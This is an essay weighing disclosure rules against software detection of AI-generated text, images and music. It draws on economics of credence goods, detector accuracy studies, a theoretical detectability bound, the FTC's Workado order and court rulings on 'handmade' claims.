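# Can Disclosure Rules Replace Technical Detection of AI-Generated Work?

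## What detection and disclosure each do

Disclosure rules require people to say how they made a work, particularly whether they used AI. Some are laws, some are terms set by a contract or marketplace, and some are only customs. Detectors are programs that examine only the finished work and estimate whether AI made it. Both exist because buyers, readers and prize juries often care who made a work, and because AI now produces text, pictures and music that most people cannot tell from human work. Whether disclosure rules can replace detectors depends on what people were using the detectors for.

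A buyer at a market stall likes a print of a heron. The seller says "I drew it", and the buyer wants to know if that is true. The buyer can check the print's size, the weight of the paper and whether the colours fade in a sunny room. A magnifying glass will usually show whether the print came from an inkjet printer or an etching plate. But the buyer may not be able to check whether a person drew the heron, because an illustrator who draws on a tablet and a seller who types a prompt can send their files to the same printer and use the same paper. If the image itself shows no sign of how it was made, the print provides no evidence either way.

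### Claims the object cannot settle

"I drew it" is a process claim, a statement about how something was produced rather than what it is like. "Free-range", "written by a human" and "handmade" (which has its own legal meaning) are also process claims.

Economists call goods that people buy on the strength of such claims credence goods. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality they learn by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine as the respective examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot establish even after using them. Their typical case was repair work. A driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether the old part needed replacing. The heron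 print is a search good for its looks, an experience good for its fading, and a credence good for who drew it.

A winemaker who sells vinegar loses customers, but this punishment doesn't work for undisclosed AI-generated work. Roe and Sheldon (2001) point out in *The Impacts of Labeling on the Production and Trade* that it depends on buyers eventually learning what they bought. Someone could hang an AI-generated picture of a heron in the hall for twenty years without learning how it was made.

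Roe and Sheldon modelled a market like this, in which all buyers prefer higher quality, their incomes are spread evenly between 4 and 10, and firms pay more up front to develop a better product. With no label, one firm enters, makes the lowest possible quality (1 on the model's scale) and charges 5, which prices out the poorest sixth of buyers. No rival enters, because two firms selling the same thing would compete the price down to nothing. If an agency rates each firm's quality and publishes the rating, two firms enter. One makes quality 1, and the other makes quality 3.42 and charges 3.77, so its customers get a better product for less than the single firm charged.

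As an argument for disclosure rules, this depends on the agency in the model, which monitors production and accurately reports what it finds. Roe and Sheldon write that labels rescue such a market "if testing and detection of cheating are possible at a reasonable cost". A self-declaration has no such agency behind it, since it is the maker's own statement and nobody checks it.

### Informing, deterring, proving

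People use detection for three jobs, and a tool can be good enough for one of them and useless for another.

One job of detection is to inform a buyer about a single item. Mistakes here are usually tolerable, since a detector that is right nine times in ten is still better than a guess. A disclosure rule can do this job instead when most sellers tell the truth, and it may do it better, because the maker knows which parts came from a machine and the software has to estimate. *Dream machine* (2026) recounts that in May 2026 YouTube's automated system labelled *Tiny Grandma*, a handmade stop-motion animation, as AI-generated. The animator would have been a better source. But a dishonest seller can also say "I drew it", so how much a buyer can trust the statement depends on the seller's reasons for not lying.

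Deterrence supplies those reasons. Suppose (the figures are invented) that calling the prints hand-drawn earns a seller an extra £1,500 over a season, and that exposure would cost £10,000 in refunds and lost pitches. Leaving conscience aside, lying pays whenever the chance of being caught is below 15%. A detector can deter sellers without being right about any particular print, as long as they believe it raises the risk above 15%. A disclosure rule raises the cost of exposure, because a seller who could once mislead buyers with a vague impression now has to make a false statement, which a fair or a court can punish. The rule does not by itself change the chance of exposure, and if that chance is close to zero, even a very large penalty deters hardly anyone.

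There is little direct evidence on how people respond to the threat of a scan. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) gave 21 people a chatbot, asked them to write opinion pieces on remote work, and warned half of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Judges then compared pieces in pairs and picked the warned writer's as the human one 54% of the time. The warning changed something, but apparently not how much the writers relied on the chatbot, because scores for overlap with AI text were the same in both groups. With so few writers, this is only a hint that people threatened with a scan may learn to hide AI use better without using it less.

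Proving a case against a particular person is much more demanding, because someone can lose a prize or a livelihood over a false positive, a human work wrongly flagged as AI-made. In May 2026 critics accused a writer of using AI for a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked the AI model Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for this. The author was cleared of misconduct. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, since the best models now identify AI prose about as well as specialised detectors do. That may be right about accuracy, but an accused writer still needs evidence to respond to, and it is hard to respond to a model's opinion.

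Under a disclosure rule, an accuser has to show only that the declaration was false, not that using AI was wrong. But that still means establishing how the person made the work, which takes the same evidence as it would without the rule. The rule helps prove this only if it also requires makers to keep and produce process evidence (drafts, layered files, tool logs), so that a missing record counts against them.

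### Indistinguishable to whom?

How much buyers must rely on the seller's word depends on who can no longer tell AI-generated work from human work. The general public may be unable to tell, or experts as well, or the best available software may fail to detect AI-generated work. In the strictest case, which is the proper sense of "indistinguishable", nobody could tell the difference from the finished work alone, whatever tools they used.

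Software can identify AI images that most people cannot. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) tested 180 crowdworkers, more than 4,000 professional artists and 13 artists with experience of identifying AI images. The crowdworkers generally could not tell human art from AI images, the professionals did much better, and the 13 did better still. Hive, a commercial classifier, outperformed all three groups and produced no false positives. Those image generators have long been superseded, so the scores are out of date, but software still outperforms the public on text. Desai and colleagues ran ten models on more than 36,000 documents, and one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, caught 97% of the fully AI-written ones while flagging one of 9,687 human ones.

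Experiments can measure how well the public distinguishes AI-generated work from human work, and the evidence is fairly one-sided. They cannot show that a work is strictly indistinguishable, because someone might later build a better detector.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and drew 34 accuracy estimates from them. Only eight were clearly better than chance: all three for voice, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text. The review somewhat understates how well experts do, because it sized its error bars by the number of raters. As a result, the eight do not include a study in which two raters spotted AI-written applications to a physical therapy course with 97% and 99% accuracy.

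Experience with AI tools seems to matter most in detecting AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to sort 300 articles, half of them AI-written. Annotators who rarely or never wrote with AI caught 57% of the AI articles and confidently mislabeled about half of the human ones. The majority vote of five annotators who constantly wrote with AI was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Individually they were less reliable, and one caught only 17% of the articles written by OpenAI's o1-pro. Most readers resemble the first group. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants gave human and machine-written news nearly identical scores for likely origin, and small open models fooled them as well as large ones did.

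Images from newer AI models are harder for people to identify. Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, found that American adults identify pictures from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but pictures from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found 54% accuracy among 165 people shown deliberately difficult portraits and photographs.

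The closest test to the market stall is one that a blogger ran in late 2024 with 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the results. The 11,123 respondents were right about 61% of the time on average. They called human pictures human 63% of the time and AI pictures human 42% of the time. If half the prints at a fair are AI-made, a buyer with those rates who concludes that a person made a print will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a buyer who guesses without looking.

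A buyer who loves a print does worse at telling whether a person made it. Respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human when it was their favourite, whether a person or AI had made it. For favourites the two rates rise to 87% and 68%, so the buyer is right only 56% of the time. Even among the respondents who disliked AI art most, those whose favourite was AI-made believed 80% of the time that a person had made it. The organiser had screened out AI pictures with obvious defects, which makes the test harder than a random sample would be, but a seller would screen them out too.

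The most quoted figure for music comes from an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, commissioned by the streaming service Deezer. Deezer (2025) reported that 97% of respondents failed to tell AI songs from human ones. Each listener heard three tracks, two of them AI-made. If passing meant getting all three right, 12.5% would have passed by guessing, but only 3% did. Listeners were therefore probably misled in some consistent way, perhaps by taking AI songs for human ones. Deezer published no accuracy per track and has its own detector to promote, so the 97% figure is better treated as publicity than as a measure of how well people recognize AI songs.

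Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, played 308 listeners pairs of songs, one from the AI service Suno and one by a human artist. When listeners identified one song as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance, and 66% of the time when the two songs closely resembled each other. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years also did better. Having a similar human song for comparison helped, but the buyer at the stall has no similar human-made heron print to compare it with.

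### Works that are partly AI

Suppose the stallholder drew the heron in ink, scanned it, and had an image generator fill in the reeds and the water. A label with only two options has to group this print either with those drawn entirely by hand or with those generated from a single prompt. Either choice misleads a buyer who cares about the difference.

Adding a middle category helps a bit. The European Union's draft code on labelling, as described in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026), has one icon for content that AI generated entirely, with no human contribution beyond prompting, and another for human content that AI has partly altered. The heron with its generated reeds would be "AI modified". A heron whose colours the artist had corrected with an AI tool might be too, though Sekwenz notes that the draft leaves the threshold for such minor help unresolved. *Human-Provenance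 Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) proposes replacing the single verdict with a record of who exercised final judgment and which stages were synthetic. This is more informative, but it requires the seller to make several claims about the process instead of one statement, and none of those claims can be verified from the print.

Detection software depends on the same threshold for how much AI use counts. Desai and colleagues scored models separately on identifying who had the ideas in a text and who wrote the prose. On prose, the leading closed models were correct at least about 96% of the time in every combination except one. When a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the words, accuracy fell to between 77 and 81%. Part of that drop comes from how the benchmarks define AI prose. They count any text that has passed through a model,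 including a set of light edits that changed a median of 2% of the words, whereas the commercial detector Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. Someone has to set the threshold before anyone can say that a detector misclassified an AI-edited text or that its author lied about it.

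## What a detector can learn from the finished work

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that give a work a score and compare the score with a cut-off. Developers collect works whose origin they know, some human and some AI-made, and adjust the program until the AI-made ones get higher scores. The program can use any difference between the two groups, including differences that have little to do with AI.

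### From a work to a score

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built such detectors. They took abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and had 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 of them. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 125 million adjustable numbers, on 3,164 of the human abstracts and one AI rewrite of each. During training, the model predicts whether a human or an AI wrote each text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After four passes through the training texts, the model can score abstracts it wasn't trained on.

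Much of what a detector learns seems to be vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector per model and tested each on every other model's rewrites. The more two models differed in how often they used each word, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). So in practice, a high score means the text is worded like the output of the models the detector was trained on.

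Other text detectors calculate their scores differently. GPTZero, as Epoch AI describes it, relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much the surprise varies through the text. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, had a language model rate peer reviews on eight named traits, such as repetition, and trained ordinary classifiers on the ratings, which lets an editor see what drove a verdict. Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose models to estimate what share of a text AI had produced, and counted 0.5 or more as AI. Detectors usually score long texts in pieces. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram scores each segment separately before producing an overall score and label.

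Image detectors follow the same steps. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) uses ready-made image networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, and trains only the last stage to recognize which lists come from AI art. Music detectors do much the same with sound recordings.

### Where the threshold goes

A detector score of 0.8 leads to an accusation only if someone decides that 0.8 is high enough. Nakajima and Mizuno ran each of their detectors on 5,000 human-written abstracts that none of the detectors had been trained on, and set the threshold so that 1% of the abstracts scored above it.

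*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) formalizes the trade-off between false positives and misses. A detector flags a work as AI-generated when its score s is at least a threshold τ. The false positive rate is the probability that s ≥ τ for a human work, and the miss rate is the probability that s < τ for an AI work. Raising τ never increases the false positive rate or decreases the miss rate. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first choose the highest false positive rate it will tolerate, say 0.5%, then set τ to stay within that cap, and then measure how much AI work the detector still catches.

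Many evaluations instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI work scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It averages over all thresholds, including ones no fair organiser would use, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still catch almost no AI work at a 1% false positive rate.

The best threshold also varies with the type of text. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, it was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés with the commercial detector Originality.ai. They deliberately chose these values using the same texts they then scored, to show each detector at its best, but a marketplace has to set its threshold in advance.

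Whoever uses a detector also has to decide what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT came out, so practically every flag was an error. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays simply "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as flags too raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. "Mixed" would be the correct label for the heron picture whose reeds came from an image generator, but it is also the label an accuser can trust least.

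A false positive rate, even a well-measured one, is the share of human texts that a detector flags, not the chance that a flagged text is human. The blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors*, by the organiser of a romance-reading community, makes the very common mistake of treating an advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 as that chance. Suppose a detector with that rate catches 97% of AI texts, and AI wrote 100,000 of a million texts. It flags 97,000 AI texts and 90 human ones, so about one flag in a thousand is wrong. If AI wrote only 1,000 of the million, it flags 970 AI texts and about 100 human ones, so about one flag in eleven is wrong.

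### Text detectors under test

Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, in six genres from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write counterparts. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 1% of the human passages in any genre as AI-written and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai flagged up to about 2% of the human passages and missed up to 7% of the AI ones. An open-source detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019, flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages.

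That August 2025 audit used AI models that are now several generations old. Epoch AI ran a harder test in June 2026, using 495 passages by 99 established writers, all published before 2022. For each writer, three newer models each read the writer's five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a one-line prompt, which gave 297 AI passages of each kind. Originality.ai flagged 19 of the human passages as AI, 16 of them fiction. GPTZero and Pangram flagged none of the human passages.

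The table puts Pangram's results there beside those from Nakajima and Mizuno, who sent it their rewritten abstracts, and from Desai and colleagues.

| Test | Pangram version | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, one-line prompt | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI, imitated style | 3.3.2 | the same 495 | 30 of 297 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewrites by GPT-5 | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 26 of 400 |
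| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer | 3.3.2 | the same 5,000 | 319 of 400 |
| Desai and colleagues, fully AI-written texts | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |

The counts in the false-positive column are very low. Zero errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true rate of 0.6%, but the larger samples narrow the range considerably. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) adds another large sample, in which Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Pangram reports a rate of 0.0041% in its *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), and these counts don't contradict it. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary English prose, though, and Pangram warns that lists, templated writing and dense equations are more likely to produce false positives.

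Definitions explain part of the gap in misses, so the 80% and the 3% don't contradict each other. Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts have human content in AI wording, and Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on that kind of text because the company uses "AI-assisted" more narrowly than the benchmarks do. Misses also depend on the subject. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed half of the scientific passages that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in imitation of real scientists, but only 1% of the imitated fiction from all three models. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 caught between 32% and 80% of AI-generated mathematical writing, depending on the test set and file format, with false positives held at 0.1%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram detected 71% of non-English AI text.

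New models cause the sharpest drops in detection. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated a detector trained on a company's earlier models and tested on its next one. The detector caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Those two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. When Pangram released version 3.3, it conceded that it had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

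Both attempts to fix this by training on all 23 models had drawbacks. Running 23 specialised detectors and flagging an abstract if any one of them fired caught nearly all the AI text, but it also flagged 12% of the human abstracts because the separate 1% error rates accumulate. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, even though its training data included examples of them.

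It is less clear how well detectors catch AI text that has been deliberately disguised. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught passages they had rewritten with StealthGPT, a tool meant to make AI text pass as human. According to The Decoder, Pangram claims that version 4 of its detector catches 98.83% of text from 13 such tools. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that automatic rewriting eliminated most of Pangram's high scores on AI text. The results probably depend on both the rewriter and the version of the detector, and a seller can try several rewriters and keep the text that passes.

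Checking one detector's results with a second detector helps less than one would hope. *AI use in American newspapers* ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them as human. At least one of the detectors was wrong about each of those 108, and nothing in the articles shows which.

General-purpose models can provide a cheap second opinion. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. These models also give reasons that an accused writer could answer, but the reasons can be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date from before language models existed as proof that a text was human-written. When it used this reasoning on human texts that AI had reworded, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

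### Images and music

Image detectors look much weaker in tests that resemble real use. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited pictures that people had circulated as evidence for claims about public events, along with 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. All ten visual detectors did worse on this set than they had on average across eight older benchmarks. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors labelled the image real. Most detectors also missed local edits to photographs, including some whose unedited originals they had correctly labelled real. This suggests they may also miss AI-generated parts of a mostly hand-drawn picture.

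*REALIS* (2026) reports an average AUROC of about 0.86 for ordinary AI images and 0.75 for ones that experts made. In one of its harder comparisons, off-the-shelf detectors averaged 0.54. Someone who sells AI pictures as drawings has a strong incentive to make the expert kind, which is harder to detect.

Detectors score better on older benchmarks partly because the training and test images can share incidental features that separate real from AI-generated work. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark overstates performance in real use, and its authors warned the makers of Chameleon, a set of test images, about a "metadata shortcut". If the real and AI-generated files in a collection carry different metadata, a detector can sort them without using the pictures. That shortcut fails on a print sold at a market stall, which has no metadata.

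There is less evidence on music. According to *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026), research in 2025 found that detectors scored very high in controlled settings but had trouble with simple changes such as resampling, and it did not settle how well they handle unfamiliar generators. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) tests this by leaving one music generator out of the training data at a time and measuring how well detectors do on that generator's songs. It also has an ordinary test, in which two of the detectors judged a sample of 1,990 human tracks and 4,500 AI ones, and it includes tracks that people and AI made together. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) found that changing a song's speed made existing detectors much less accurate. Its own detector reached an F1 score (which combines missed songs and false flags, with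 1 as perfect) of up to 0.986 on such songs, but was only partly robust to changes in pitch. The paper still argues against automatic penalties, because a false positive can do a musician irreparable harm.

### The Workado order

A fair organiser who buys a detector to avoid relying on sellers' word must still rely mostly on the detector company's word for its accuracy. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against one such company's claim. Workado advertised its AI text detector as over 98% accurate across all types of text, according to the Federal Register (2025). Chris Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said it "did no better than a coin toss", and the National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content.

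The FTC also alleged that the cause was the underlying model's training, which suited only academic text, although Workado said it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. This is a commercial example of the problem in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiments, where a detector is used on a kind of text missing from its training data.

The commissioners approved the final order 3–0, on 28 August 2025 according to Mondaq. Workado may make claims about a detector's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and it has reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file compliance reports after one year and then annually for three more years. The order regulates advertising. It sets no maximum error rate and offers nothing to writers the tool wrongly flagged. Buyers would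 also have needed more than an honest accuracy figure, because a program that labels everything human is 95% accurate if AI wrote 5% of the texts.

### What no detector can beat

Better training data might fix all of these failures. In March 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that every possible detector would still face a limit.

The limit depends on how much human and AI output overlap. Take any rule for flagging works, and subtract the share of human works it flags from the share of AI works it flags. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap that any rule could achieve. It is 0 if the two kinds of work are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap. From the definition it follows at once that

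true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

Plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold, and the curve has to stay under that line, which stops at 100%. The area under the curve is the AUROC, and the area under the capped line gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI works is 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. To catch 90% of AI works while wrongly flagging only 1% of human works, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

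Suppose a fair receives 1,000 prints, 100 of them AI-made, and the total variation distance (TV) between the AI and human prints is 0.05. If the organisers hold false positives at 1%, their detector can flag at most 6% of the AI prints, or 6 prints, and it will flag about 9 of the 900 human ones. Even at that maximum, 9 of the 15 accusations, or 60%, are wrong, and 94 AI prints go undetected. Better software can't improve on this, because the 6% limit applies to even the best possible detector.

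The bound allows a detector with no false positives. If one AI print in twenty contained something no person would draw, TV would also be 0.05, and a detector that looked only for that thing would flag 5 of 100 AI prints, miss the other 95, and flag no human prints.

The theorem doesn't show that TV really is that small. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that it shrinks as models improve, based on a toy language for which they could compute TV exactly and rough estimates for successive sizes of GPT-2. For text, TV has since grown instead. The inequality also means that TV is at least as large as any measured gap between a detector's true and false positive rates. Pangram's rates of 97% and 0% on Desai and colleagues' documents therefore put TV for that collection at roughly 0.97 or higher. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites mostly got past Pangram, but they were still distinguishable, because a detector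 that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on Muse-Glimmer alone caught 97% at a 1% false positive rate.

I would not expect this to hold for everyone who wants to cheat, and the theorem explains why.

The theorem covers any pair of distributions, including one person's drawings and the output of a model tuned to copy that person. Epoch AI tested a weaker form of imitation, with five sample passages and no tuning, and the miss rate rose from zero to 10%.

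### Many works from one seller

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied within weeks in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the theorem but pointed out that it concerns a single sample, whereas someone checking a social media account has hundreds of posts. For a set of n independent works, the relevant TV is between whole sets, and it approaches 1 as n grows, as long as the TV for one work isn't zero. They estimated that the number of works needed is proportional to 1/TV². In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

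Go back to the fair where TV is 0.05, and suppose the organisers know of a feature that turns up 5 percentage points more often in AI prints than in human ones. For one print it is nearly worthless. For a large batch, they can count how often it occurs and see whether the share is nearer the human rate or the AI rate. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) caps the chance of a mistake in each direction at exp(−n × 0.05²/2). Setting both to 5%, for a combined error of 10%, gives

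n = 2 × ln(20) / 0.05² ≈ 2,400 works.

This number of prints is an upper bound. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about 1,100, even in the hardest case, where the feature appears in half of all prints. If the feature never occurs in human work, 45 prints are enough. But a 5% chance of condemning an honest seller is far too high for a ban, and cutting both error rates to one in a thousand raises the upper bound to about 5,500.

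Few illustrators have 2,400 prints, but pooling is more useful with a mediocre detector than with a nearly useless one. Suppose a detector flags 1% of human works and 20% of AI works, about the share of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts that Pangram caught. It would be a poor way to judge a single print, but it could support a rule to investigate any seller with four or more flags among 50 works. If the errors are independent, this rule picks out an honest seller about once in 600 cases and misses an all-AI seller about once in 180.

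Pooling works in this way assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but one seller's works share a style, a subject, a language and often a template, so the errors are not independent. Suppose the 1% false positive rate arises because the detector flags everything by one honest seller in a hundred and nothing by the other ninety-nine. Pooling then doesn't help. One honest seller in a hundred still gets accused, now with 50 flags out of 50, which looks like overwhelming proof.

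Real detectors probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Nakajima and Mizuno cite earlier research in which detectors flagged non-native English writers more often, and Originality.ai's false positives in Epoch AI's test were almost all in fiction. Patterns like these can make the results for a seller's works correlated, which reduces the evidence they provide together. Under a rule from survey statistics, if the results correlate at ρ, then n works count as about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at just 0.01, 2,400 works count as about 96, and no number of works counts as more than 100.

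Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent works by adding a term that grows with the size of each dependent group and the strength of the dependence. They conclude that detection is still possible for any total variation distance above zero. That seems right for an account that posts on many unrelated topics, but doubtful for someone who repeatedly draws herons. Comparing a seller's new work with their older work can help, though new sellers have no such record. If a detector already flags half of what an illustrator made in 2019, its flags on this year's prints are very weak evidence of AI use.

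Sellers who mix AI and human work are also harder to catch. If a tenth of a seller's prints are AI-made, the 5-point difference shrinks to half a point, and the ceiling rises a hundredfold, to about 240,000. For these sellers, it makes more sense to estimate the share of AI work than to give a yes-or-no verdict. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) does something similar for individual books. It runs Pangram on successive stretches of each book, calculates the share that Pangram does not label as human, and treats a share above 25% as substantial AI text.

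Pooling a detector's results across a seller's catalogue favours policing accounts over individual items, with a different kind of penalty. A pooled result is evidence that the catalogue contains more AI work than the seller declared. It doesn't identify which prints are AI work, so it can't support a refund to the buyer of a particular print, but it is a reasonable ground for asking the seller for drafts and layered files. Sellers can weaken this evidence by spreading their work over several accounts, so the platform has to know who is behind each one. A streaming service with thousands of tracks from one verified uploader has enough material for pooling, but the organiser of a fair, with forty prints on a table, has enough only if the detector is already fairly good at judging single prints.

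## Consumer law on false handmade claims

A seller who says "I drew it" about a picture that software generated is probably already breaking the law, even where no rule mentions AI. Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom forbids false statements about goods, including how they were made. American courts and agencies have applied it to machine-made goods sold as handmade and to imported jewellery sold as Native American work. In the jewellery cases especially, investigators had to find proof outside the object itself.

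### The American deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to a congressional committee. A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Because a claim need only be "likely to mislead," the FTC doesn't have to show that any buyer was actually deceived. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. Foolish readings don't count, and the FTC's example is the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC presumes that any express claim is material, since a business is unlikely to advertise something it thinks buyers don't care about. Where it can't presume this, it accepts as evidence a higher price for goods with the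 claimed feature, a reliable consumer survey or credible testimony.

"I drew it" meets nearly every part of the FTC's deception test. It is an express claim, its meaning is plain, and the FTC would presume that it matters to buyers. The remaining question is whether the claim is false, and the test doesn't help answer it.

The FTC also explains in the letter that it examines a practice closely before bringing a case over an inexpensive product that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers who disappoint these buyers lose their repeat business. A heron print may be inexpensive, but its buyer can't tell who drew it, so this reason for restraint doesn't apply.

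### A ring designed by software

Under the FTC's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018), a seller may call jewellery "handmade" only if the maker used hand labour and manually controlled methods for all shaping and forming from raw materials, and for all finishing and decoration. Those methods must let the maker vary the construction, shape, design and finish of every part of each piece. Raw materials include sheet, wire, ingots and casting grain, but not blanks or ready-formed parts. For terms such as "hand-engraved" and "hand-polished", only the named operation must be done by hand, with the maker controlling its type, amount and effect.

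Suppose a jeweller describes a ring to a design program and gets back a three-dimensional model. A machine prints the model in wax, a foundry casts it in gold, and the jeweller files it, sets the stone and polishes it at the bench. The ring is not handmade, because a machine gave it its shape, but the jeweller can truthfully call it hand-set and hand-polished. According to National Jeweler's *From Conclave* (2019), lawyers from the Jewelers Vigilance Committee, an American trade body for legal compliance, told jewellers at a 2019 conference that a piece created with design software isn't handmade, and that they should boast about the specific step they did by hand.

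If the program produces only a picture of a ring, and the jeweller makes the ring from gold wire with a hammer and a file, the ring seems to be handmade under the wording of the guides, even though software generated the design. The definition covers shaping, forming, finishing and decoration. It mentions design only in requiring that the maker's methods allow changes to it, which working with a hammer does. The trade body's advice could be read more strictly, but the FTC's text is about the making. So even when a jeweller uses "handmade" honestly, a buyer can't learn from the word whether a person designed the ring, and would need a separate statement about AI.

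The FTC's jewellery guides are a limited model for other goods. They cover jewellery and articles made of precious metal or pewter, but not prints or books, and they aren't binding. If a jeweller ignores them, the FTC can sue, but it must still prove deception under the general test. The guides are useful in covering claims implied by pictures, logos and brand names, so a photograph of an anvil beside a cast ring might count as a claim that the ring was handmade.

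### "Handmade" vodka and bourbon

Distillers had no such definition, so when American buyers sued over "handmade" spirits in the mid-2010s, judges had to decide what the word meant. They reached different conclusions.

In May 2015 Robert Hinkle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed a suit over the word "handmade" on Maker's Mark bourbon, which the buyers said was made by large machines. Hinkle reasoned that a person can knit a sweater by hand but can't make bourbon by hand, at least in the quantities a national brand needs, and that no reasonable consumer could think otherwise. Tushnet (2015), in *"Handmade" is too vague to be actionable for bourbon*, goes through the other meanings the buyers then proposed. If the word meant "in small units", they hadn't disputed the label's limit of 19 barrels a batch. If it meant close human attention, they had no facts to contradict the distiller's account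 of its careful tending. Hinkle also rejected the idea that it ruled out big or modern machines, because he found nothing in the word about the age or size of equipment. If it merely suggested greater value, it was puffery, the legal term for vague praise that nobody takes as a statement of fact. Tushnet, a law professor, objects that knitting needs tools too, so the question for both sweaters and bourbon is which tools count as hand tools.

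A federal judge in California dismissed another suit against Maker's Mark. The judge held that a reasonable consumer wouldn't take "handmade" to mean that the distillery used no equipment or automation, according to Fox Business' *Judge rejects lawsuit accusing Maker's Mark of false advertising*.

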